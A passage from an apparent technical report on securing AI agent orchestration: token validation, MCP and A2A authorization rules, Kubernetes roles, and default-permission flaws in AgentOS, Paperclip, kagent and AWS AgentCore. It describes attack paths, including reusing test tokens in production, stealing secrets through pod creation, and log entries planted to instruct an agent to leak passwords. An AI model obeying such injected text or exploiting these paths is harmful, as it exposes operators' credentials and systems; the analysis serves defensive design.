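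2. **Issuer.** Anyone can set up an identity provider and sign tokens with it. The service therefore has to compare the issuer's name with the one it expects, and use only that issuer's public keys.
3. **Audience.** The identity provider may issue tokens for 30 of the company's programs. The service accepts hers only if it finds its own name, `agents-prod`, in the audience claim.
4. **Expiry.** The service compares the expiry time with its clock. It normally doesn't ask the identity provider whether the token is still good, so a token can go on working after the company has dismissed its owner. With a 15-minute token, that gap lasts at most 15 minutes.
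5. **Scopes.** A scope is a named permission in the token. Her token lets her start the coding agent, but if she asks for the deployment agent, the service refuses.

A failure in any of the first four steps should produce error code 401, and a missing scope should produce 403, as in Kubernetes. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, divides the work similarly. The issuer establishes who the caller is and what access someone has granted the caller. The receiving server then decides whether the token is valid there and whether its own policy allows the call.

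### What AgentOS checks

Agno's AgentOS, a server that runs agents and offers them through an API, makes these steps separate settings. According to Agno's *Security & Auth*, an installer turns on signature checks and scopes by setting `authorization=True` and supplying a public key. The scope `agents:coding:run` would permit running one agent, `agents:*:run` permits running all of them, and `agent_os:admin` gives full access, including to stored conversations and memory.

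AgentOS defaults to `authorization=False`. A login can still apply if the installer has put a verification key or a shared secret in the server's environment; otherwise, there is apparently no general login. Even with authorization on, it checks a token's audience only if the installer also sets `verify_audience=True`.

Suppose the example company runs two copies of AgentOS, one for tests and one for production. Every employee is an administrator on the test copy, where there is nothing to protect. Both copies accept tokens from the company's identity provider, which signs them all with the same key. The trainee signs in to the test copy, receives a token with the audience `agents-test` and the scope `agent_os:admin`, and sends it to production.

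The trainee's token for the test server has a genuine signature, the right issuer, a scope that permits everything, and an expiry date that hasn't passed. Only the audience is wrong, so if production doesn't check it, the token makes him an administrator there. Someone who breaks into the poorly guarded test server can also collect the tokens that employees send to it and use them in production until they expire.

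If the company used Agno's own control plane to issue tokens, it would copy a public key for each installation. Provided those keys differ, the signature check alone would reject the trainee's token. Companies that connect their own identity provider face the greatest risk, and they are also the most likely to believe they have been careful.

Agno may have left the audience check off because identity providers fill in the audience differently, and a wrong value would lock everyone out. But an operator would notice a lockout quickly, as they would a role that is too narrow. AgentOS also has a sensible default for the expected audience, its own identifier, which the installer can change.

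An installer can list several public keys, which also affects the issuer check. AgentOS tries the keys in turn until one verifies the token. Suppose the company adds the key of a contractor's identity provider so that two outside developers can sign in. Nothing in Agno's description ties a key to particular users or scopes, so the contractor's provider could presumably issue a token that names the head of operations and includes `agent_os:admin`. AgentOS loads its keys at startup, so if an attacker steals a signing key, the company has to remove the matching public key and restart the server before the attacker's tokens stop working.

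AgentOS intentionally leaves some pages open, including its health check and documentation. Kubernetes has a similar option to limit anonymous requests to named paths. When a developer adds a new API path, AgentOS enforces scopes there only after the developer specifies which scopes that path needs.

### Paperclip

A service that checks every credential correctly is still unsafe if it gives credentials to the wrong people. Paperclip is open-source orchestration software that its developers advertise for running companies without human staff. Its users define agents in configuration files, and an agent can run commands on the server. *Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, 2026) describes three vulnerabilities that Oasis Security researchers found in the software.

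In the mode that required a login, Paperclip by default let anyone register without confirming an email address. A new user could then request an API key and approve the request herself. The key had what Paperclip calls board-level rights. Only an administrator of the whole installation could create a company directly, but a user with board-level rights could create one by importing it from a file. The file could define an agent that ran a command of the attacker's choice on the server, so a stranger could register and run commands there without guessing or stealing anything.

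Anyone could grant themselves a login to this installation, so requiring one didn't keep anyone out. An operator who tested it would have found only that it rejected requests without a credential and that every request it accepted came from a known account. Approval helps only if it comes from somebody who already has authority and isn't the person asking. A service can safely let strangers register if a new account can do nothing until an administrator gives it a role. Kubernetes treats new service accounts this way.

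Mascellino (2026) reports in *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* that Paperclip version 2026.416.0 blocked the attack by requiring an installation administrator for the imports it relied on. The flaw had a severity score of 10.0.

Paperclip's local mode, by contrast, required no credential. It listened only on the loopback address and treated every request that arrived there as the administrator's. A web page could exploit this through DNS rebinding. Browsers normally stop a page from reading what another site returns, and they tell sites apart largely by host name. But the owner of a host name can point it to the visitor's own machine while the page is open. The browser still treats them as the same site, so the page can send requests to Paperclip and read the responses. If a developer opened such a page while running Paperclip, the page could import a malicious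 agent and run commands on her computer.

Local-only access is therefore worth having because it limits who can connect, but it doesn't authenticate callers. A service that also needs to identify its callers must require something that a web page can't supply. A generated secret would have been enough here, because the page couldn't read it. Paperclip's developers instead made the local mode check the host name in each request, according to Mascellino. That stops this attack, because the browser sends the attacker's host name, but other programs on the machine can send the expected name.

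In the remaining, more ordinary vulnerability, several parts of the API returned data to anyone because the developers had forgotten to add an authorization check. Layani points out that each part had to opt in to authorization, so a single omission exposed it. If the API had required authorization by default, the same omission would have produced an error message instead of a leak.

Oasis sells products for managing the identities of agents and other programs, so it benefits from attention to such flaws. It doesn't report any attacks on real installations.

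### What MCP requires

Agents and tool servers often come from different developers, so the protocols between them influence which checks exist. The current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, makes authorization optional, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). Servers that support authorization over HTTP "should" follow the specification's rules, a word that in standards allows exceptions for good reasons. Tool servers that run as a process on the client's machine take their credentials from that machine's environment instead.

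A server that answers every stranger can thus comply fully with MCP, which probably helps explain why Microsoft found so many open ones. Developers who do follow the authorization rules have to meet much stricter requirements:

- The client sends a token with every request and never puts it in the web address, where logs would record it.
- When the client asks for a token, it names the server it wants to use.
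- The server checks that the token's issuer intended it for that server, and rejects all others.
- The server never passes the client's token on to another service. If it needs to call one, it gets a separate token.

The ban on passing tokens along follows from the audience check. If the coding agent's MCP server forwarded the agent's token to the code host, the code host would have to accept tokens intended for a different service. Anyone who ran a tool server could then collect the tokens agents sent it and use them at the code host.

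MCP therefore requires the check that AgentOS leaves off by default for its own API. WorkOS (2026) says developers often omit it, although the companion requirement that clients name the server has existed since June 2025. WorkOS sells authentication services and gives no count, but the claim is plausible because a missing check is easy to miss until someone abuses it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), naming the server ties the token to that server only if the authorization server, which issues the tokens, supports the feature.

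The July version strengthened the issuer check. An agent that uses many tools may deal with several authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one could try to trick the client into handing over a code or token from an honest one. When a response includes the issuer's name, the client must now compare it with the name it recorded at the start. Authorization servers are advised but not required to include the name. If a server neither includes it nor advertises that it will, the client proceeds without the check. The developers expect to make the name compulsory in a later version.

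The protocol no longer keeps sessions, so each request must be self-contained. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), each request now includes the client's name and version. This is useful for statistics, but clients supply the information themselves, so a malicious one can give any name. Amazon's online shop similarly requires shopping agents to identify themselves with a line of text in their requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals* compares this to asking visitors to state their names at a door that nobody is watching.

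MCP also affects how much a token permits. A server that rejects a request for lack of a token should list the scopes the request needs, and the client should ask for only those. If the server lists none, the client asks for every scope that the server advertises as supported. That advertised list is meant to contain only the minimum, but if a developer includes every scope, clients will request them all. When an agent later needs another scope, the client adds it to the ones it requested before, so a token can accumulate permissions during a long job.

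### What A2A requires

In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), each agent publishes a card, a short file that lists its skills, its address and the credentials it expects. Another agent reads the card, obtains a credential and sends a task.

A2A has stricter authentication rules than MCP. AI Era's *A2A Protocol* quotes version 1.0 as requiring servers to authenticate every request, using the caller's credentials and the requirements on the server's card. Production systems must also use encrypted connections. An earlier version from A2A Protocol had the same authentication rule and left clients to obtain their credentials outside the protocol.

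The rule is less strict than it sounds, because each server decides what its card requires. Under a literal reading of the rule, a server whose card lists no requirements may have nothing to check. A2A accepts keys, tokens and mutual TLS, so a server can also choose a plain shared key, with all its weaknesses.

In A2A, the server decides what an authenticated caller may do. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that a card can name the scopes for each skill separately. In the example cluster, the deployment agent could require one scope for reporting which version of a program is running and another for installing a new version. The agent can also stop mid-task and ask for further authorization.

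Cards can include an optional signature that lets a client confirm the card came from the domain it names. Without a signature, an attacker who can alter the deployment agent's card could replace the address and receive tasks meant for that agent, perhaps with tokens attached. The signature identifies only the card's publisher, so the agent that reads the card and sends a task needs its own credential.

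### Authentication between agents

AWS's guidance for agents is stricter than either protocol. AWS asks for authentication on every connection between agents, and between agents and other services, and accepts mutual TLS, signed tokens or workload identity from the platform. Agents should have identities separate from people's. An agent working for a user should carry a signed statement of the user's identity, and should never take over the user's credentials. The agent's permissions determine what it may do for the user.

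AWS ranks organisations on five levels. At the lowest, agents share keys, some use the same roles as people, and nobody can tell from the records whether a person or an agent did something. At the second, every agent has its own role, and the company issues certificates where it needs mutual TLS. Most of the higher levels describe Amazon's own products. AWS presents no evidence that organisations at level four have fewer incidents than those at level two, so a company could reasonably adopt the principles and ignore the ranking.

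Authenticating the connection may not be enough when messages are stored before delivery. Suppose the research agent puts its findings in a queue, and the deployment agent collects them ten minutes later. Mutual TLS can prove to the queue that the research agent is connecting, and to the deployment agent that it has reached the real queue. But an attacker who controls the queue could change the findings in between, and mutual TLS wouldn't detect it. AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration* therefore recommends that agents sign messages that pass through queues or cross between trust zones, which are groups of agents with similar roles and risks.

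If the research agent signs its messages, the deployment agent can verify who wrote them and that nobody has changed them. The signature will still be valid if the research agent copied a hidden instruction from a web page into a message. Signing helps investigators trace the instruction back to the research agent, but the deployment agent still has to decide whether the research agent's findings may ever cause an installation.

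*AAuth-Protocol* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, the main standards body for the internet, would have agents sign their requests with their own keys. A server could then decide what to allow based on the agent's identity alone, without an identity provider. The IETF hasn't adopted the draft as a standard.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to turn this collection of methods into practical guidance. It began in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST received about 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said that more respondents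 preferred extending existing standards to cover agents than creating new ones.

NIST's advice so far also favours extending existing standards. In August, NIST blamed the loss and misuse of long-lived tokens for many serious incidents over the years, and said that short-lived agents should have equally short-lived credentials. It recommended starting from existing standards, including SPIFFE, DPoP and OAuth 2.0, the framework on which MCP's token rules are based. In September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines to help organisations protect tokens from attackers.

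Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed on 27 October with ten design principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be limited, temporary and easy to revoke. The rules about what it may do should be separate from the model that decides what to attempt, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions.

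A secret shared by everyone who uses an orchestration service doesn't meet these principles, because it can't show which agent acted or who launched it. Separate workload identities would solve part of the problem, but the service would still have to record that it started the coding agent for the billing developer, since Kubernetes can only show that the service requested a pod.

The principles are guidance, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. It plans to run demonstrations with commercially available products, then publish a practice guide with example configurations.

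## What should the orchestration service itself be allowed to do?

Authentication limits who can send commands to the orchestration service, whose own role limits what those commands can do in the cluster. The role should be based on the service's work, which in the example cluster is to start agents, track their progress, collect their results and delete their pods.

### From operations to a role

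A Kubernetes permission combines a verb, such as `create`, with a type of object, such as pods. nogoo9, which publishes an MCP server that starts workspaces for agents, lists the permission each of the server's operations requires. The example service needs almost the same permissions.

| Operation | Permission in `agents` |
|---|---|
| Start an agent | `create` on pods |
| Find agents and follow their status | `get`, `list` and `watch` on pods |
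| Find out why an agent crashed | `get` on pod logs |
| Stop an agent | `delete` on pods |
| Collect results | None, because agents send them to the service over the network |

nogoo9's server can also `patch` pods to change their labels or resource limits. The example service never does this, and the permission would also let a caller replace the image of a running container, which turns a working agent into a different program.

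The whole role fits in a few lines:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: agent-starter
  namespace: agents
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods"]
  verbs: ["create", "get", "list", "watch", "delete"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

The administrator attaches this role to the service's account with a role binding in the `agents` namespace, which gives the service six permissions in that namespace only. The role lists each object type and verb by name because, according to the Kubernetes documentation, a wildcard also covers object types added to the cluster later.

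The service may need one permission outside the namespace. If it asks Kubernetes to verify the tokens agents use to report back, it needs `create` on `tokenreviews`, which an administrator can grant only for the whole cluster. This permission is fairly harmless because it reveals only whether a token is valid and whose it is.

The role doesn't let the service read secrets, create or attach roles, or act in the other nine namespaces. It also excludes two permissions whose risks are less obvious: editing a namespace's labels, which may let the service switch that namespace to a looser security policy, and creating persistent volumes (units of disk storage), which would let it create a volume that exposes a node's own files. If an agent needs a disk, the service can request one from storage that an administrator has set up.

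The service shouldn't start privileged pods either, but a role can't prevent that, because permission to create pods covers every kind of pod.

### How pod creation reaches the secrets

The role doesn't protect the 20 secrets in `agents`. Suppose an attacker has taken control of the service and wants the key the company uses to sign contracts.

1. He has the service request a pod that receives the secret `contract-key` and runs a command to print it.
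2. The API server checks whether the service may create pods in `agents`, and it may.
3. Kubernetes places the secret in the pod, and the command prints it to the pod's log.
4. The service reads the log, which its role permits.

The API server never checked whether the service may read secrets, because the service never sent a request to read one. A single pod could name all 20 secrets. Removing the log permission wouldn't help much, since the command could send the key over the network instead.

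An operator can easily miss this. Lee (2023), in *GitLab*, tests a narrowed role with `kubectl auth can-i`, which checks with the API server whether an account may perform a given action. The command helps catch mistakes, but it would return "no" if the example company used it to check whether the service may read secrets.

Service accounts are a bigger problem than secrets here. The service can run a pod under any account in the `agents` namespace, including `deployment`, which can change programs in the other nine namespaces. Each changed program can then receive any secret in its own namespace. The stranger can therefore reach all 200 secrets, as he could with cluster-admin, though he needs one more step. The rule against escalation doesn't stop him because he never writes or attaches a role. The limit of 20 secrets holds only if no account in `agents` has rights outside that namespace.

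The same applies to any object that makes Kubernetes create pods. For example, kagent lets people define agents as objects in the cluster, and version 0.10 added a field that copies every value in a named secret into the agent's pod, according to kagent's *Release Notes*. Anyone who can define agents can therefore, in effect, read secrets.

### Separate namespaces and an admission check

The company can close most of this gap by changing what is in the namespace. Suppose the agents need two of the 20 secrets (the model provider's key and the repository token), the service needs three for itself, and the other 15 belong to programs such as the MCP server.

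It moves the service and its three secrets to a new namespace, `orchestration`. The service can still start agents, because a role binding in `agents` can name an account from another namespace, but it cannot create pods next to its own secrets. Lee uses the same arrangement for GitLab's deployment program, putting it in one namespace and the software it installs in another. The 15 unrelated secrets also move out. The deployment agent and its account go to a third namespace, where the service has no role. The deployment agent now runs permanently and receives requests over the network, so it can check each one before acting.

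A stranger who misuses the service to start pods can now reach two secrets. If he controls the service's process, he also has the three secrets the service uses, for a total of five.

An admission check can narrow this further. The one built into Kubernetes, Pod Security admission, can enforce the published standards against privileged pods, but those standards don't restrict which secrets or accounts a pod may use, so the company needs a rule of its own. For a pod *p*, it could require

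account(*p*) ∈ {`research`, `coding`} and secrets(*p*) ⊆ *S*(account(*p*)),

where *S*(`research`) contains only the model provider's key and *S*(`coding`) also contains the repository token. A pod for the research agent could then never receive the repository token.

The rule has to cover every place where a pod request can name a secret. A check that looks only for secrets delivered as files will miss those delivered as environment variables (named values that a program receives when it starts). The rule should also require an approved image and forbid requests that replace the program the image normally starts. Otherwise, the stranger could pick an approved image, have it run a shell under the `coding` account, and copy the repository token.

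Two more settings limit the damage from an open or misdirected service. A quota on pods would stop a stranger, or a model that starts sub-agents in a loop, from filling the cluster. The company can also keep agents off the nodes that run the deployment agent, as Kubernetes recommends for separating untrusted pods from powerful ones. An agent that escapes from its container then won't find the `deployment` token on the same machine.

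All this takes more work than writing a role. The company has to maintain three namespaces and a list of permitted secrets, and a new agent that needs a third secret won't start until someone adds it to the list. But most of the design is the same for every customer, so the service's developers could include that part in the installation package.

### kagent's permission settings

kagent shows how slowly a wide default can change. Its agents act on the cluster through a separate tools component, for which Mori's change of February 2026 made cluster-admin optional. With `rbac.readOnly`, the component can only get, list and watch core Kubernetes objects, and it can read secrets only if the operator also turns on `rbac.allowSecrets`. Switching off `rbac.create` leaves the role to the operator.

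Mori also removed two role bindings that pointed to roles that never existed in the chart. Missing roles normally cause permission errors, but these apparently caused none, probably because cluster-admin already permitted everything. A wide role can therefore also hide mistakes in the narrower ones.

The default is very probably still cluster-admin. In October 2026, the recommended installation of kagent, then at version 0.10.3, loaded the ready-made agents and tools without any step to restrict them. In August, the main chart set none of Mori's three options, so the tools chart's own default applied. The release notes for versions 0.9 and 0.10 describe dozens of changes, but none to that default. Version 1.0, which is in alpha testing, would be a natural point to change it, since users expect a major version to break some things.

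kagent's controller, which starts the agents, has permissions of its own. By default, they cover the whole cluster. An operator can list namespaces in `rbac.namespaces`, and the chart then creates a separate role in each. A release of the project's MCP controller on 30 March 2026 added the same option there and, according to kagent's *Releases*, accompanied parallel changes to the tools and the main program. But the list must include the namespace where kagent itself is installed, or the installation fails. The controller therefore keeps its rights in the namespace that holds its own secrets.

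kagent does have one good default here. It creates a separate service account for each agent unless the operator names one. This separation is weaker than it looks, because the agents' cluster tools all run in a single MCP server, which uses one account. If the operator makes that account read-only, the agent that diagnoses problems works as before, but the one that installs programs with Helm can't install anything. To give the two agents different rights, the operator would need a second tool server.

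Operators can also write their own role. Vapora, a separate project that deploys kagent, gives it a role that applies across the whole cluster. The role lets kagent create and delete jobs (objects that run a pod until its task is finished) and read pods and logs, but not secrets. In the example company, kagent could use this role to create a job in any of the 10 namespaces and attach any secret there, so leaving secrets out of the role would protect none of the 200 secrets.

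### Octopus and GitLab

Software that doesn't use AI can also have wide default permissions. Octopus and GitLab both make deployment tools that install a program in the customer's cluster to carry out instructions from outside. Both companies call this program an agent, although it involves no AI model.

Octopus divides the work between two accounts. A permanent pod receives and schedules jobs, and its account can manage pods, logs, settings and secrets only in its own namespace. For each job, it starts a short-lived script pod that does the installation. The script pods' account has full administrator rights over the cluster by default, but an operator can restrict it to a list of namespaces or write custom rules for it.

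An orchestration service could sensibly copy this division, but it protects less than it seems to. The permanent pod starts script pods in its own namespace, so the administrator account must be in that namespace too. Anyone who controls the permanent pod can therefore start a pod under that account.

Octopus's documentation also includes a sample configuration named "No Secret Access Production Agent". It permits every action on deployments, services and configuration objects in all namespaces, and doesn't list secrets. But a Kubernetes deployment creates pods, so a script with these rights can create a deployment whose pods receive any secret in the cluster. An operator who trusted the name would wrongly believe that the agent couldn't access secrets.

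GitLab's *Installing the agent for Kubernetes* says that the default installation gives the program cluster-admin permissions "for simplicity". It tells readers not to use this default on production systems and to create an account with the minimum permissions first. Lee described the same default in October 2023, and it was still there in July 2026. Warning users about a default evidently doesn't put much pressure on developers to change it.

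In *Add namespaced admin RBAC option*, a contributor to GitLab's chart proposed letting users list the namespaces in which the program would be an administrator. At the time, users could either accept cluster-admin or turn off the chart's roles and write their own. The contributor wanted the list because nothing otherwise prevented one team's deployment from interfering with another's. Listing namespaces is easier than writing a role, so more operators would probably do it.

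The same default is riskier in kagent than in Octopus or GitLab, because a model chooses what kagent's tools do, but someone can review the steps of a conventional deployment before it runs.

### The case for wide defaults

Developers have reasons besides convenience for choosing wide defaults. vCluster's *Least Privilege Mode* explains that the program vCluster runs in the cluster asks for broad permissions by default to support all features and minimise operational overhead. Customers who switch to narrower permissions must turn off automatic upgrades, because the program needs wide rights to upgrade itself. An installation with narrow permissions could therefore be less safe than one with wide permissions if it stays on a version with a known flaw that an upgrade would have fixed.

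DataRobot's *Limited admin permissions* describes a similar drawback for an AI platform. A customer can install the platform with a restricted account, but a new version may add object types or roles that this account can't create. Someone with cluster-admin permissions therefore has to prepare the cluster before each upgrade, which can delay upgrades if that person is on another team and slow to respond.

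The argument for broad permissions is strongest for agents that repair clusters. A fault in a billing program might come from a full disk, a broken network add-on or a bad upgrade in another team's namespace, and nobody knows in advance which it will be. Robusta makes software that responds to alerts in Kubernetes clusters, and its *Read-Only Service Account* lists what customers lose without write permissions: automatic repairs such as restarting pods, control over repeated alerts, live debugging inside containers, and anything else that changes the cluster. A company that bought the software to fix problems at night would lose most of its benefit.

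These drawbacks don't justify giving cluster-admin to the orchestration service. An administrator's account can supply the wide rights that upgrades need for a few minutes each month, and the service can run on a narrow role the rest of the time. A repair agent may need wide rights, but the service that starts it doesn't, provided the agent's account is in a namespace where the service can't create pods.

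A wide default can make installation fail for users with limited rights. One user reported on GitLab that the standard installation command produced errors because he had rights in only one namespace of a university-style shared cluster and couldn't create cluster-wide roles. He then edited the generated files by hand, but that version also failed because it included permissions for every object type. A default limited to one namespace would have suited him better.

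Some agents also work well with fewer permissions. HolmesGPT, which investigates problems in clusters, can by default read non-sensitive objects in all namespaces but can't change them, according to its *Kubernetes Permissions*. Investigation needs no write access. Intergral's monitoring program for Kubernetes comes with a read-write role and a read-only one, and installs the read-write role unless the operator selects the other. Other charts could offer the same choice but make the read-only role the default.

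### Separate identities and temporary rights

If a company separates permission to inspect systems from permission to change them, a repair agent can have broad access without permanent power to make changes. When the billing program stops responding at 3 a.m., for example, the agent could already have permission to inspect it and receive temporary permission to repair it.

1. An agent whose account can only read finds that one of the program's pods has run out of memory and needs a restart.
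2. It sends this finding to an approval program, which contains no model.
3. The engineer on call approves, and the approval program attaches a role in `billing` to a second account, which the company uses only for changes.
4. A worker under the second account deletes the pod, and Kubernetes creates a fresh one.
5. After 20 minutes, the approval program removes the role.

The role in step 3 needs only `delete` on pods. Permission to edit the billing program would also allow a restart, but it would let the worker attach any of the 20 secrets in `billing` to that program. If the company needs three such repairs a week, the second account can make changes for 60 minutes a week, or 0.6% of the time, so a token stolen from it at a random moment will probably permit nothing.

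Temporary rights help less against a poisoned web page or log entry, because that attack happens while the agent is working and the rights are active. Protection against it comes from the role's narrow permissions and from the engineer, who sees the proposed change before it takes effect.

Kubernetes has no built-in way to make a role binding expire. hoop.dev's *Least privilege access for AI agents on Kubernetes* cites this as a reason to enforce time limits outside the cluster's role system, though hoop.dev has an interest in that conclusion because it develops a gateway that does this. The example company's approval program has to remove the role itself, and if it crashes after step 3, the role stays in place until someone notices. The program must also be able to attach roles, which makes it a valuable target for attackers, but Kubernetes can limit it to attaching this one role.

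Requiring approval also has drawbacks. The engineer has to wake up, and the billing program stays down until she does. hoop.dev warns that people who have to approve everything start approving by reflex, and recommends letting low-risk requests through. The company might allow restarts without approval and wake the engineer only for changes to a program's configuration. It would then be accepting the risk that a misdirected agent could restart pods all night.

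An approval also has to come from the right person. kagent can require approval before an agent uses a given tool. Version 0.10 lets a user share a conversation through a link, and if the user makes it interactive, anyone who opens it can approve tool calls as though they were the owner. On a kagent installation with no login, a stranger could probably both request an action and approve it.

jiwool0920, the developer of a personal project built on kagent, keeps the write path outside the cluster. Only one of the project's agents may propose changes. It writes them to a branch (a separate copy) of the repository that describes the cluster and opens a draft for review. The agent has no tool for merging the draft, so a person always does that, and separate software then applies the result. Every change leaves a record that someone can reverse. This suits planned changes better than emergencies,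 and whoever can merge drafts now in effect controls the cluster.

### What read-only access reveals

An agent without write access can still do harm. Tyk's *Read-only agents are still a data leak* examines a published walkthrough for an agent that answers questions about a cluster. The agent's role lets it get and list pods, pod logs, events, services, configuration objects and namespaces, but not change anything. Tyk sells API management and presents this as an API problem, but it carefully describes what the agent can see.

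A pod's description includes its environment variables, so anyone who can read the pod can read a password written there directly. If the developer used a Kubernetes secret instead, the reader sees only the secret's name, though that still shows an attacker which program has the password. Configuration objects often contain passwords too, because people use them as a convenient substitute for secrets.

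Logs are usually worse, because programs print things their developers never meant to record, such as customers' email addresses and the contents of requests. Logs can also turn read access into write access. Tyk cites a flaw in the secrets-store CSI driver, a widely used storage add-on, that caused affected versions to write service account tokens to their logs. If a token belonged to an account with write permissions, an agent that could read the logs could have used it to make changes.

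Suppose a read-only agent in the example cluster covers all 10 namespaces, and one program in each has a password in its environment variables. The agent can read those 10 passwords even though it can't read any of the 200 secrets. Mori's read-only role and HolmesGPT's default can both expose passwords in this way, to the extent that they cover pods in every namespace.

The agent in the walkthrough used a model that ran inside the cluster, but an agent that uses an outside provider sends every log line it reads out of the company as part of a prompt, even without an attack. An attacker can also add text to many logs by requesting a web page that doesn't exist, and that text could instruct the agent to pass on the passwords it has found.

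A company can reduce the leak by giving the agent a role in only the namespaces it looks after, and by granting access to logs separately from access to pods, which Kubernetes allows. It can also restrict the agent's network connections by running it in a sandbox with a list of permitted outside addresses, which kagent has supported since version 0.9. That would block a message to an attacker's server, but an outside model provider has to be on the list and would still receive whatever the agent puts in its prompts.

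## What should a started agent receive from the agent or user behind it?

When an agent starts a sub-agent, the orchestration service has to decide what the sub-agent may do. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) explains why two simple answers fail. An agent that inherits all of the user's permissions can delete a file it only needs to read. An agent that works only under its own identity may lack access that the job requires. It may also have access that the user lacks, which makes it a confused deputy.

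A better rule is to give the new agent only the permissions that meet three conditions. If *U* is what the user may do, *P* is what the parent (the agent that started it) may do, and *T* is what the task needs, the new agent gets

*E* = *U* ∩ *P* ∩ *T*.

Each set prevents a different mistake. *U* keeps the trainee from using the deployment agent to install a program he isn't allowed to install himself. *P* keeps an agent from starting a sub-agent to do something the agent itself isn't allowed to do. *T* keeps a sub-agent from receiving every permission that its user and parent both hold. Software outside the model has to compute the intersection, because a misled parent would ask for too much.

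### A chain of three agents

Suppose the billing developer has permission to read and write to the billing repository, read internal documents, search the web and read a test database. She asks a planning agent to replace the date library. The planning agent starts a coding agent, which starts a testing agent.

| Agent | What its parent may do | What the task needs | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
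| Planning | All five (the developer's own permissions) | Read and write the repository, read documents, search the web | Those four |
| Coding | Those four | Read and write the repository | Both |
| Testing | Read and write the repository | Read the repository, read the test database | Read the repository |

The testing agent can't read the test database, even though its task requires it and the developer has access. The planning agent didn't foresee the need, so neither it nor the coding agent has that permission to pass on. Someone has to ask the developer for it, which takes time. But if the testing agent could use her permissions directly, a misled coding agent could obtain anything she can access by starting a sub-agent to fetch it.

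*U* still matters after the first step because the developer's own rights can change. Without such a change, each agent's permissions would already lie within hers. If she moves to another team at noon and loses access to the billing repository, an agent started at one o'clock shouldn't get access to it, even if its parent still has a working token.

Now suppose all three agents share one credential. It must include every permission that any of them needs, so each agent holds all five, for a total of 15 instead of seven. The tests run without an error, which is probably why teams do this. But the testing agent runs code from the new library, which strangers wrote, and the shared credential lets that code change the repository and read internal documents. The company also can't withdraw the credential from one agent without stopping the other two.

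*T* is the hardest of the three sets to determine because it depends on the plan. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of preparing a report: processing approved records locally, or sending a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it requests, even though the task can be done without the extra ones. Zhou and Zhang propose looking first for an adequate plan π whose required permissions *A*(π) are all in the current grant *G*, and asking the user for more only if no such plan exists.

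A planner may need to gather information before it can compare plans, so Zhou and Zhang also suggest authorizing limited exploration first. In the example, the planning agent could start with read access to the repository, discover that the tests use a database, and then ask the developer for all the required access in one request.

### One role for every agent in the account

A default role can ignore all three sets. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is an AWS service for running agents. Its starter toolkit creates an agent's runtime, a store for its memory, a repository for its container image, and a role. Unit 42 found that the role the toolkit created by default covered resources across the whole AWS account, not just the agent's own:

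- **Memory:** The agent could read and alter what every other agent had stored from its conversations.
- **Code interpreters:** It could run code in any interpreter in the account. Interpreters have roles of their own, so the code ran with the interpreter's permissions, not the agent's.
- **Images:** It could download every container image, including those of programs unrelated to agents.
- **Runtime:** It could start any other agent, including one with wider permissions.

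Unit 42 named this "Agent God Mode". An attacker would first have to take control of one agent. To use another agent's memory, they would also need its identifier, but the researchers obtained one. An identifier is a poor substitute for a permission check because developers don't usually treat it as a secret.

Suppose the example company deploys 20 agents this way. Each can call the other 19, so there are 20 × 19 = 380 possible pairs of caller and target. If only one orchestrating agent may call the others, there are 19 pairs. With *n* agents, there are *n*(*n* − 1) pairs in the first case and *n* − 1 in the second, so the difference grows quickly as the company adds agents.

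If an attacker takes over one of the 20 agents at random, the default role lets him call the other 19. Under the narrower arrangement, he can call them only if he has taken over the orchestrating agent, a 1 in 20 chance, so he can call an average of 0.95 other agents. He can still put instructions into the answers that any other agent he takes over returns to the orchestrating agent.

Unit 42 reported the problem on 17 November 2025 and received AWS's clarifications on 28 January 2026. AWS then warned in its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing and that it doesn't recommend them for production. It told Unit 42 that the roles "should never be used in a production system". Unit 42 doesn't report any change to the roles themselves.

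In June 2026, AWS's *Runtime Permissions* still showed a role that let an agent download images from every repository in the account. The page advised developers to narrow the role for production and recommended a newer command-line tool for new projects. It didn't include the warning that Unit 42 quotes. It presented automatic role creation as a benefit because one command sets up everything.

The toolkit creates the agent's memory and image repository, so it could limit the role to them by name. AWS's production example does this for images by limiting the agent to one repository named after it. A wide role does little harm in a test account that contains nothing valuable, but most developers would notice no difference if the narrower role were the default.

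Unit 42 reports no attacks on AWS customers, and its parent company sells software that finds excessive permissions. But AWS agrees that the roles don't follow least privilege, so the finding doesn't depend on an estimate of how often attackers use them.

### How many sub-agents can one request start?

The number of sub-agents matters as well as their permissions, because each one is another program that an attacker can mislead. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* lists that assistant's default limits. Sub-agents can start others, to a depth of five, and each agent session can have five active children. A separate setting lets each session run eight children at a time.

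The size of the largest tree depends on whether these limits apply to each session or to the whole tree. OpenClaw applies both to each session separately, and a nested agent doesn't use up the main agent's slots. A session reaches the limit of five children before the limit of eight, so the second one has no effect by default. One main agent can therefore have up to

5 + 5² + 5³ + 5⁴ + 5⁵ = 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905

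active sub-agents. The documentation describes no limit on the total. A real installation would probably run out of memory or exceed its model provider's limits long before this, but neither protects the company from a large bill. Lowering the maximum depth to two would reduce the total to 30.

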